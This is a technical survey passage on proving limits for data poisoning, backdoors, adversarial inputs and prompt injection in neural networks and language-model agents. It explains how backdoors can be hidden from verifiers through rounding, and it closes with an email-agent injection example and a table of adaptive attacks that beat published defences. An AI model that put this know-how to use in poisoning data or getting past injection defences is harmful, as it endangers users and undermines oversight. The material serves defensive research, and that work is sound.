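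Suppose 100 models vote on the next token of a text. The leading token gets 60 votes, the runner-up 25 and a harmful token 2, with the other 13 scattered among other tokens. The gap between the leader and the runner-up is 35, so 2k + 1 can be at most 35 and k at most 17. The table shows what happens as the attacker moves votes away from the leader.

| Votes the attacker moves | Leader | Runner-up | Harmful token |
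|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 25 | 2 |
| 17 to the runner-up | 43 | 42 | 2 |
| 18 to the runner-up | 42 | 43 | 2 |
| 29 to the harmful token | 31 | 25 | 31 |
| 30 to the harmful token | 30 | 25 | 32 |

Seventeen changes can't displace the leader, but eighteen can. Forcing the harmful token takes 30 changes, or 29 if the rule for ties happens to favour it. Ghitu and Wicker call their method for finding this second number Targeted Partition Aggregation. It assumes that the attacker takes votes from the leader until the leader is level with the runner-up, then from both of them equally, and so on down the list. (The formula in their preprint gives a different number for this example, so it is safer to count the votes directly.)

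The two numbers can be much further apart. If two harmless words get 50 and 45 votes and the harmful token again gets 2, three changes can put the second harmless word ahead, but it takes 31 to make the harmful token win.

This method is impractical for large language models when k is as large as the attacks in the previous section. To certify a prediction against 250 poisoned documents, the gap has to be at least 2 · 250 + 1 = 501 votes. Even if all the models agree, the developer needs at least 501 of them, each trained separately on its own shard. If only 90% agree and the rest all choose the same alternative, the developer needs 627. The largest model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues was trained on about 260 billion tokens. Split 501 ways, that leaves about 520 million tokens per model, which at the usual 20 tokens per weight is enough for a model with 26 million weights, 1/500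 the size of the original.

Splitting the data into more shards always gives more votes but leaves each model less data to learn from. Hanneke and colleagues use a similar scheme to achieve their optimal rate. They make about seven times as many shards as the attacker can make changes, so the attacker can affect only about a seventh of the shards. If the attacker could make 250 changes to a set of 50,000 examples, each model would learn from fewer than 30 examples.

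### From one token to a whole answer

Certification is harder for language models because they generate each token based on the ones before it. A certificate for the tenth token holds only if the first nine stay the same. An attacker who can change the third token changes the input that all the models use to predict the tenth, so their votes may be quite different.

Ghitu and Wicker deal with this by certifying every position and taking the smallest k. If no attack within the budget changes the first token, the models vote on the second token given the same preceding text, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. A close vote on one early token can therefore weaken the certificate for the whole answer. All the models must also vote on one token before any of them can start on the next. To reduce the waiting, each model can write a phrase of, say, five tokens, and the models then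 vote on whole phrases. But with longer phrases, the votes split among phrases that differ by only a word.

A developer might want to certify either of two properties, stability or validity. An answer is stable if the attacker can't change any of it. A chemist following a written procedure needs stability, since 2.2 grams in place of 2.3 could matter. For most answers, stability is stricter than necessary. For example, it makes no difference whether advice on cleaning a kitchen begins with "You" or "To". An answer is valid if the attacker can't turn it into one of a set of harmful answers chosen in advance, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia. Validity is usually much easier to certify, as the example with 50 and 45 votes suggests. But it covers only the wordings on the list, so the same bad advice in other words needs a separate certificate.

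The largest test concerned agents that call external tools. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples involving 150 tools into 500 shards of 100 examples, and fine-tuned a copy of a small open model with about a billion weights on each shard. For the median test case, they certified that an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent issue a different valid call. The maximum with 500 models voting is about 250, so the models were almost unanimous in at least half of the test cases.

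The ensemble called the right tool 67% of the time, against 40% for the same model without fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker give no figure for a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so their results don't show how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. Speed is a bigger problem. On one graphics processor, the ensemble took about 150 seconds to answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all 500 models at once could bring the time back to 0.3 seconds, but would take far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers makes the ensemble about six times faster, since the models can share the rest of the computation, but it lowered the median certificate to 163 examples and the accuracy to 54%.

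The proof covers only the 50,000 fine-tuning examples, not the pretrained weights that all 500 models started from. If someone had planted a backdoor in those weights, every model would have inherited it, and a unanimous vote for the attacker's answer would have received the highest possible certificate.

In a second set of experiments, Ghitu and Wicker certified models trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. This stage of training teaches an assistant to refuse harmful requests. With only 20 shards, the plain vote can't certify against more than nine changes. The table gives average lengths, in tokens, for the smallest of their three models. The first row is the certified stable opening, which uses a variant of the vote that adds a run-off between the two leading tokens. The second row is the certified length before an attacker could induce the harmful answer.

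| Training examples changed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable opening | 8.1 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Length before the harmful answer | 20.8 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 9.2 |

The paper's headline figure of eight stable tokens applies to an attacker who changes a single example. Against an attacker who changes nine, the average certified opening is shorter than one token. Ghitu and Wicker also certify 100 prompts together, so the attacker must choose one set of shards to corrupt for all of them. Against nine changes, this raises the certified length before the harmful answer from 9.2 to 22.9 tokens. For the stable opening, the run-off gives better figures at every budget in the table. A joint certificate is useful against an attacker who wants to affect many conversations, but it doesn't protect any particular prompt from an attacker who targets only that one.

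Ensembles may do better in practice than the proofs guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data so that a trigger would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. This raised the frequency of such mentions by 48.9 percentage points in one single model and by 5.7 points in the corresponding ensemble. No certificate covers that much poison, and each shard presumably contained about 10% poison too. But each model in the ensemble trained for only a twentieth as many steps as the single model, so it saw about a twentieth as many poisoned examples. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, this alone could explain much of the improvement, and an attacker who knew about the ensemble could respond by adding more poison.

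### Following the training run

Another family of methods leaves the model unchanged and analyzes the training process. These methods aim to calculate the effect of every possible poisoned data set in one pass.

Decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of simple tests to it, show this most simply. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* describes a tool called Antidote and gives an example with a training set of 13 numbers, each labelled white or black. The best single test is whether a number is at most 10. Seven of the nine numbers that pass are white, and all four that fail are black, so a new number, 5, is labelled white. This label would be the same if any two training examples had been planted. Whichever examples are removed, up to two, the best test stays the same. The share of white among the numbers that pass it ranges from 5/7, if two white examples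 are removed, to 1, if two black ones are. Because the share is always above one half, 5 is always labelled white, and there is no need to train a tree on each of the 92 possible training sets. On a larger data set of handwritten ones and sevens, Antidote took 90 seconds to prove that one image would be classified as a seven even if up to 192 training examples were poisoned. Checking this by retraining would have required about 10⁴³² trees.

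Antidote is sound but not complete, because it works with ranges and the ranges are sometimes wider than the truth.

Neural networks learn through a long series of small adjustments to the weights, so a similar method has to follow every one of them. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, describe an earlier method of this kind, Abstract Gradient Training, which Sosnin and others introduced in 2024. In each step, the training algorithm takes a batch B of examples and updates the weights θ by

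θ_new = θ_old − (α/|B|) · Σ gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient for example i (the direction in which its error grows fastest) and α is the step size. The method replaces each weight with a range that contains every value it could have under any allowed attack. Suppose the step size is 0.1, a batch has 100 examples, and each gradient lies between −1 and 1. Then one poisoned example can move a weight by at most 2 · 0.1/100 = 0.002 in that step. The next step starts from a range of weights instead of a single value, so even the clean examples now have ranges of possible gradients, and the ranges widen again. After the last step, the checker tests whether every combination of weights within the final ranges gives the same prediction.

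The ranges grow faster than they should because the method assumes an attacker could push each weight to its worst value independently, though no single data set would do that to all of them at once. Small data sets make this worse because each example has more influence. On the small problems that Sosnin and colleagues tested in 2026, existing methods of this type certified a test accuracy of 0%.

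An exact alternative is to write the attacker's choices, every step of training and the final test as one large optimisation problem, with a yes-or-no variable for each training example that records whether the attacker changed it. A solver then searches for the attack that does the most damage. If it finishes, it has found the worst possible attack and proved that none is worse, so the method is sound and complete. If it runs out of time, it still gives a valid limit on the damage, though perhaps a loose one.

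The method can handle only tiny problems. The models in the experiments have a single linear layer, and the training sets have between 80 and 320 examples. On a set of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour which labels an attacker should flip to do the most damage, but only for attackers who flip at most five. The method is mainly useful for research, for example to show how far other certificates are from the exact answer.

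The range method and the exact method both assume fixed initial weights and a fixed order of examples, with each poisoned example in the same position as the one it replaces. The certificate therefore applies to one training run with one random seed, and a developer who retrains with another seed needs a new certificate. The proof does not cover an adversary who inserts extra examples, which shifts later ones into different batches, or one who can choose the seed.

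### Limits from privacy

Differential privacy began as a way to protect people whose records are in a data set. The training algorithm adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the result, and this limits the effect of a poisoned record too. Let M be the training algorithm, and let D and D′ be data sets that differ in one example. M is differentially private with parameter λ if, for every set O of possible results,

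Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ exp(λ) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O].

(The usual symbol is ε, which stands for error in this section.) If the data sets differ in k examples, one can get from one to the other in k steps and apply the inequality at each step. This gives the group bound

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ exp(kλ) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O].

Let O be the set of models that approve a certain fraudulent loan, and suppose that training on clean data produces such a model once in 1,000 runs. With λ = 0.01, 250 poisoned examples can multiply this rate by at most exp(2.5), to about 12 in 1,000, which would be a useful guarantee. With λ = 1, seven poisoned examples push the bound above 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. Developers who train neural networks privately often accept a λ of 1 or more, because the noise needed for a much smaller value tends to ruin accuracy. They also tend to use a looser definition of privacy that allows a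 small extra probability of failure, which also grows with k.

In principle, Chornomaz and colleagues use this approach to reach the best possible rate against targeted attacks. Their learner, modelled partly on a standard tool from differential privacy, picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's error on the training data rises. A large network has far too many possible rules to do this directly.

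The group bound limits the probability, assessed before training begins, of a bad result. It doesn't certify the particular model that training produces, and it fails if the attacker controls the random numbers used for the noise.

### Attackers who also change the input

The certificates based on votes and on training runs each cover one exact input. A bank might certify that its model would reject a certain loan application even if an adversary had changed up to 17 training examples. If the applicant then changes the last digits of the requested amount to a trigger, the model receives a different input, and the certificate no longer applies.

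The bank can compute a new certificate for each application as it arrives, including any trigger it contains. If the gap between the votes is large enough, models trained on clean data would have given the same answer to this application, so a backdoor planted with 17 or fewer examples can't have caused it. A backdoor that did change the answer would leave a small gap, so the bank could send applications with small gaps to a human. The bank has to check every input, and the check can't rule out that clean models would also get the altered application wrong, as they do with adversarial examples.

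BagFlip, which Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni published in 2022, guarantees in advance that the answer to an input would stay the same even if an attacker had altered both the input and up to a given number of training examples, provided that each alteration changes no more than a set number of features. The developer trains many models, each on a small random sample of the data with some features and labels changed at random. At the time of use, the developer also randomly changes the input before giving it to each model, and outputs the most common answer. Because every model is trained on noisy data and given a noisy input, a few deliberate changes to either have only a limited effect on the votes. The guarantee draws on randomised smoothing, a technique for certifying predictions against altered inputs.

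The limit on features determines which triggers BagFlip covers. These can include a sticker that changes a few pixels, but not a trigger that depends on writing style, because that changes most of the words in a text. The noise must also be strong enough to hide the attacker's changes, and more noise makes the models less accurate.

### Stable answers that are wrong

A certificate shows that the attacker didn't change an answer, but the answer may still be wrong. Hanneke and colleagues point out that a model that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly stable but useless. They show that the error rate under attack is at most the error rate without an attack plus the share of inputs whose predictions the attacker could change. If a model trained on clean data is wrong 5% of the time and the attacker could change 3% of its predictions, the error rate under attack is at most 8%.

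When Ghitu and Wicker certified answers phrase by phrase, some later phrases were more stable than earlier ones. They found that the models had tended to fall back on stock refusals, and they think the small amount of data in each shard made this worse. A developer who picked the training method with the highest certificates might end up with the assistant that refuses most often. A better measure is the share of test inputs on which the answer is both correct and certified, with test labels from a source the attacker couldn't write to.

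A certificate is also useful when the data was already poisoned before the developer received it. If the attacker made at most k changes, then the clean data set is at most k changes away from the one the developer has. The certificate covers every data set within that distance, so training on the clean data would have produced the same answer. Antidote's definition starts from this situation. It considers every version of the given training set with up to n examples removed, since any of these might be the data set before the attacker added to it.

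The certificate fails if the attacker made more changes than it allows for, and the developer can't detect this from the calculation. Suppose 65 of 100 models would have chosen a safe token and 20 a harmful one if trained on clean data. An attacker corrupts 40 shards and moves 40 votes from the safe token to the harmful one, so the harmful token wins by 60 to 25. The developer sees a gap of 35 and computes a certificate against 17 changes. That certificate is accurate, because 17 further changes wouldn't displace the harmful token.

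The value of k therefore has to be based on knowledge of how the data was collected. For a web crawl, where an outsider can plausibly plant hundreds of documents, k would have to be at least in the hundreds. A company that buys its fine-tuning examples from 100 contractors can limit the risk better by putting each contractor's work in a separate shard, so that a dishonest contractor controls one vote however many examples they poison. A gap of 35 votes then protects against 17 dishonest contractors, provided that the company knows who wrote each example and that no one has signed up under several names.

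## Proving a limit on what an altered input can do

An attacker who never touches the training data can still alter the input at the time of use, and a poisoning certificate for the original input doesn't cover the altered one. Proofs against such alterations take the trained model as fixed. Given a model f, an input x and a distance r, they aim to show that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

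A model with this property is locally robust at x with radius r. The double bars stand for a distance, and most work uses one of two. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to two levels. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

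The proof depends only on the final weights, so it holds even if someone poisoned the training data or edited the weights after training. But it covers only inputs within a distance r of x.

### When an attack finds nothing

One way to check a model for local robustness is to attack it. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the input in small steps in the direction that increases the model's error fastest, and moves it back within distance r of x whenever a step takes it further. If PGD finds a misclassified input, the model isn't robust at x, but PGD can fail to find one that exists.

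Defences that withstand known attacks have often failed against new ones. In 2016 Papernot and others reported that a training method called defensive distillation had cut an attack's success rate from 95% to 0.5%. A year later Carlini and Wagner published attacks that succeeded every time against networks trained this way. In 2018 they and Athalye examined nine defences from a single conference and broke six completely and one partly. Most of these defences had left in place the inputs that fooled the model but made the gradient useless for finding them, so earlier attacks failed while the new ones found such inputs another way. In 2020 Tramèr and others broke thirteen more defences, whose inventors had already tried to design attacks against them.

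Researchers can also hide such inputs on purpose. SoundnessBench, a set of test problems in the field's annual competition, consists of networks with misclassified inputs placed where PGD has trouble finding them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that every problem in the 2025 version contained such an input, so any tool that claimed a proof almost certainly had a bug.

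Papers on the subject often report two figures. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs on which a strong attack fails to produce an error, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the correct answer can't change. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out, accuracy under attack is never lower than certified accuracy. The model's true robustness lies between them.

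### Following a range through the network

A proof has to cover infinitely many inputs at once. The simplest method, interval propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range. Take a tiny network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), output = h₁ − h₂.

The function max(0, z) is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), and many networks are built from it. Suppose the model approves an application when the output is above 0.75. At x = (0.5, 0.5) the output is 1, so it approves. To check robustness with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, let both inputs range over [0.4, 0.6] and work forwards:

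1. x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.8, 1.2], and so does h₁.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.2, 0.2], so h₂ lies in [0, 0.2].
3. The output is at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and at most 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

The method can't certify the approval because its lower bound, 0.6, is below the threshold. Yet no allowed input gets the application rejected. The output is 2x₂ if x₁ is at least x₂ and x₁ + x₂ otherwise, and neither can fall below 0.8. An output of 0.6 would require x₁ to be both 0.4 (to make h₁ small) and 0.6 (to make h₂ large). The bound [0.6, 1.2] is sound, but it is loose because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently, much as the range method for training runs did with the weights. In a deep network, the looseness grows from layer to layer.

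### Tightening the bound

A better method tracks how each unit depends on the inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that this method can exactly represent a "stable" ReLU, one whose input range lies entirely on one side of zero, because it acts as a linear function over that range. If the range crosses zero, the method has to approximate.

In the example, h₁ is stable and h₂ is not. Over the range [−0.2, 0.2], h₂ never rises above the straight line 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Substituting this line for h₂ gives

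output ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1 ≥ 0.7.

This improves on 0.6 but is still below 0.75. The next step is to split the problem at the unstable unit. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, h₂ equals exactly x₁ − x₂, and where x₁ < x₂, it equals 0. The minimum is 0.8 in both cases, which proves that the approval is robust.

Branch and bound repeats this many times. The verifier computes a bound for the whole region, stops if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits the region in two and tries again on each part. It ends with a proof or an input that breaks the property, so given unlimited time it is sound and complete for ReLU networks. But 50 unstable units can produce up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about 10¹⁵, so the method is practical only if good bounds eliminate nearly all of them early.

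SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers instead look for a counterexample. The best-known one for neural networks is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes the solver as always keeping a value for every variable, even if some values contradict each other, and repairing the contradictions one by one. For example, when looking for an output below 0.75, it might try x₁ = x₂ = 0.4 with h₁ = 0.8 and h₂ = 0.1, which gives an output of 0.7. But h₂ has to be max(0, 0) = 0, and correcting it raises the output to 0.8. If such repairs keep failing, the solver splits on h₂ as above and finds no solution in either case, which proves that no counterexample exists. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many problems need no splitting.

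### Why some networks defeat every verifier

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it is as hard as many other problems that no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. One of these, 3-SAT, asks whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true.

A small network can encode any such list, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit max(0, c − a − b) equals 1 if the clause above is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of one such unit per clause, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. A second output rules out fractional inputs by adding up x − max(0, 2x − 1) over all inputs x. For x between 0 and 1, this quantity is zero only at 0 and 1. The first output can therefore reach 1 while the second stays at 0 exactly when the clauses have a solution,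 so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve every 3-SAT problem fast.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition included 100 networks built on this principle, with up to 100 variables each. Because the designer knew the answers in advance, the networks also tested whether the verifiers were correct.

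The theorem concerns the worst case, and a developer can train a network to be easy to verify. Another set of problems in the competition comes from ReluSplitter, a tool designed to create harder tests. It rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more unstable units. A dishonest supplier could use this method to make a customer's verifier run out of time, and the customer would see only a network that was hard to verify. A timeout doesn't falsely certify the network, however, and the customer can refuse models that the verifier can't finish checking.

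### What verifiers can handle now

The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to another 1,182. That is a high share, but the problems had time limits and many involved small networks. The networks in one classic set, for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, have five inputs and 300 hidden units each.

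For image classifiers, the clearest figures come from six seven-layer networks that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained to be certifiable. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains slightly larger ones in 200 classes.

| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
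|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images right, so making a network certifiable greatly lowers its accuracy, even at radii that a person would hardly notice. The first two rows also show how computing time affects the results. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it would reach 74.6% if every image on which the verifier timed out were robust, while the standard network could reach at most 72.6%. Nobody can say which is more robust until a verifier finishes the remaining images.

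The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million weights. The 18 verification problems for this network range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 numbers in the image. The verifier's work depends on the network's size, how much of the input the attacker may change, and how many units become unstable as a result.

### Bugs and rounding errors

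A verifier is a program, so its results may be wrong. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from α,β-CROWN. They counted none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months, largely with an AI coding assistant. In the long term, the organisers aim to have each tool output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

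Rounding is harder to deal with. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round every result, and different machines round in different places. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. The 2026 rules settled such disputes by fixing one software version for all checks, which makes the scoring reproducible but doesn't help a user whose hardware differs. An honest developer can mostly ignore these borderline cases, but they matter more when the developer is malicious. Zombori and others showed in 2021 that someone who designs the weights can exploit rounding to hide a backdoor from a complete verifier. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

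### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a new one, g. To classify x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, asks f for the class, and returns the class that f gives most often over many repetitions. Let pA be the probability of the leading class and pB that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

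R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left.

Moving x by a distance δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much, whatever f is. In the worst case, the leading class's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − δ/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + δ/σ). The two shares are equal when δ = R.

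With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 · 4.652 ≈ 1.16. If an attacker moves the input by 0.5, the leader's share is still at least about 91%. The guarantee ends at 1.16, where the two shares could be equal.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the verifier estimates it by sampling, and the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. If all n noisy copies get the same class, the verifier can conclude with 99.9% confidence that the chance of any other class is below about 6.9/n. This follows from the same argument as the 3/n rule, with a 0.1% chance of error instead of 5%. With σ = 0.5, this certifies a radius of about 1.2 from 1,000 copies and 1.9 from 100,000.

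Sampling works here because the verifier draws the noise, and the radius depends only on how f responds to it. The result holds even if f contains a backdoor, as long as the attacker can't choose the random numbers. Random testing couldn't protect the bank from Snoogle's backdoor, because the attacker decided how often the trigger would appear in use.

The proof applies only to the smoothed classifier g. Each answer from g requires many runs of the network, and a developer who deploys f instead to save money has no guarantee. The noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. That radius allows an attacker to change one colour value of one pixel by half its range, or to change all 150,528 numbers in a typical ImageNet input by about a third of one brightness level each. *An Overview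 and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes by changing the noise, and BagFlip adds noise to the training data as well.

### Transformers and language models

Language models use an architecture called the transformer, whose outputs are harder to bound than those of the networks above because it multiplies together values that both depend on the input. The two vision transformers in the 2026 competition have about 70,000 weights each, and their designers had already simplified them for verification. They classify around 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the competition tests their robustness at a radius of 1/255. The largest model in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues has about 180,000 times as many weights.

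Text also has no natural notion of a small change, so many methods work on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts words. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested its method on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified the next token for 40% of the 50 inputs. Replacing one word with another typically moves the embedding much further than 0.002.

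These certificates are also not proofs, because one term in the bound is estimated from samples and then doubled for safety. Multiplying by 1.5 instead would have certified 54%, but the larger factor was needed to eliminate false certificates at the edges. With doubling, checks on 150 distinct inputs to GPT-2 and a smaller model found no false certificates. By the 3/n rule, certificates could still fail on up to 2% of similar inputs, and an attacker would look for inputs unlike those tested.

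*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) offers more modest certificates, which guarantee that a model will keep performing well on randomly perturbed versions of a prompt, except for a permitted share of failures, such as 10%. This is useful against typing errors, but an attacker can pick prompts from that 10%.

### Choosing which inputs to cover

A local robustness proof is useful only if the attacker's changes stay within r, and many don't. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees hardly affects what a person sees, but it may switch pixels along an edge from black to white, an ℓ∞ distance close to 1. The largest radius in the table above is 8/255, or about 0.03. A paraphrase may share no words with the original sentence, and a prompt injection adds whole sentences.

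Some researchers have responded by describing the realistic changes directly. In the competition's MetaRoom problems, the attacker moves or turns the camera. The designers calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement and ask for a proof that covers every image within those ranges. The movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The ranges also include many images that no camera could take, because they let each pixel vary independently.

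Another approach puts a second network in front of the classifier. For handwritten digits, one set of problems uses a generator that takes a digit and a few control numbers and produces a slanted version of the digit. The verifier treats the two networks as one and lets the control numbers vary within a fixed distance of their average values for that digit. The proof covers only the images that the generator produces from those values, and testing is needed to check whether they include real slanted digits. An adversary who poisoned the generator's training data might be able to stop it from producing certain images.

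For text, the safeNLP problems start from sentences that a chatbot must recognise, such as a user asking whether it is human. Variants of each sentence are made by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. The variants are converted into embeddings of 30 numbers, and the verifier must prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing them. This handles rewording much better than a fixed radius does, but a new paraphrase may still fall outside the box. The proof also covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 weights, not the much larger model that produces the embeddings.

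The difficulty mostly disappears if the model has few inputs and each has a clear meaning. The verifier can then cover every possible input instead of only those near a given one. The competition includes controllers with two to six inputs, and the tools must prove a safety property over the entire input range. Since 2026 its standard format can also express properties that compare several runs of a network. The bank in the earlier example could check whether any two loan applications that differ only in the last three digits of the amount can get scores more than 0.01 apart. If the verifier proves that no two can, Snoogle's trigger can't be in those digits. The bank needs access to the weights, the network must be fairly small, and the bank must repeat the check for other fields and combinations of fields. A later section describes backdoors built so that such a search would never finish.

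### Robust and wrong

Like a poisoning certificate, a robustness certificate can apply to a wrong answer. If the model misclassifies x, a certificate at x proves that it also misclassifies everything nearby. Certified accuracy excludes such cases, but once the model is in use, nobody has the correct labels needed to identify them. A large radius also does not show that an input is genuine. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the certified radius around the attacker's input, within which the classifier keeps giving the wrong answer.

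A certificate can rule out a backdoor trigger only if the trigger's change to the input falls within the certified radius. The backdoored digit classifier by Gu and colleagues gave the attacker's answer when one corner pixel was bright. On a scale from 0 to 1, turning that pixel from black to white moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of 1. If a smoothed version of the classifier had a certified radius of 1.16 around a clean digit, the bright pixel couldn't change its answer, even if no one knew the trigger existed. The yellow note on the stop sign is too large a change for such a certificate to cover. If it covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of the three colour values by half its range, the distance is about 17. A verifier could then correctly certify "stop" around the clean sign and "speed limit" around the sign with the note.

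## Untrusted text read by language-model agents

A robustness certificate for an image covers small changes to its pixels, so it is little help when an agent reads a stranger's email, where prompt injection works by adding new text. Developers have mostly responded by training models to ignore injected instructions and by adding filters. Neither method comes with a proof that it works. The existing guarantees come from the design of the system around the model, and they depend on assumptions that an attacker can sometimes violate.

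### Why a radius doesn't work

An email assistant reads its instructions and the emails in a single prompt, so developers mark where each email starts and ends and train the model to treat the text in between as data. But the marks are also tokens, and the model's response to them is learned behavior that other tokens can override. Programmers avoid a similar weakness in databases by sending the command and the data separately, which an ordinary language model doesn't allow because it has only one input.

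A radius large enough to include an injected paragraph would also include many honest emails that the agent should treat differently. A list of forbidden sentences doesn't work either, because "Please send the signed form to the address below" is harmless in a message that the user wants the agent to act on, but is an attack when it appears in a web page that the user only wants summarised.

The harm is also harder to define. A stop sign has one correct label, but whether an action is harmful depends on what the user wanted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Email assistants often mark messages as read, and the summary looks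 normal to the user. A verifier therefore has to specify which actions count as failures, as well as which inputs a proof should cover.

Dziemian and colleagues cite a series of demonstrated attacks on commercial products. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have shown Microsoft's Copilot to be open to hijacking. Bad text can also do damage when nobody wrote it as an attack. The same paper recalls that Google's AI search summaries once suggested putting glue on pizza because they drew on unreliable web pages.

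### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Inventors of a defence often test it on a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took 12 published defences and tuned their attacks to each one. Some of the 12 were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These are some of the results for prompt injection:

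| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompts that emphasise the user's task | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate filter | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | A second run with a hidden dummy task | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

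Fixed attacks had succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting methods. The adaptive rates come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which defence is best. Some of the conditions favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, and their automated attack on the filters could see each filter's confidence score. But they also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who had less information and did better. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them.

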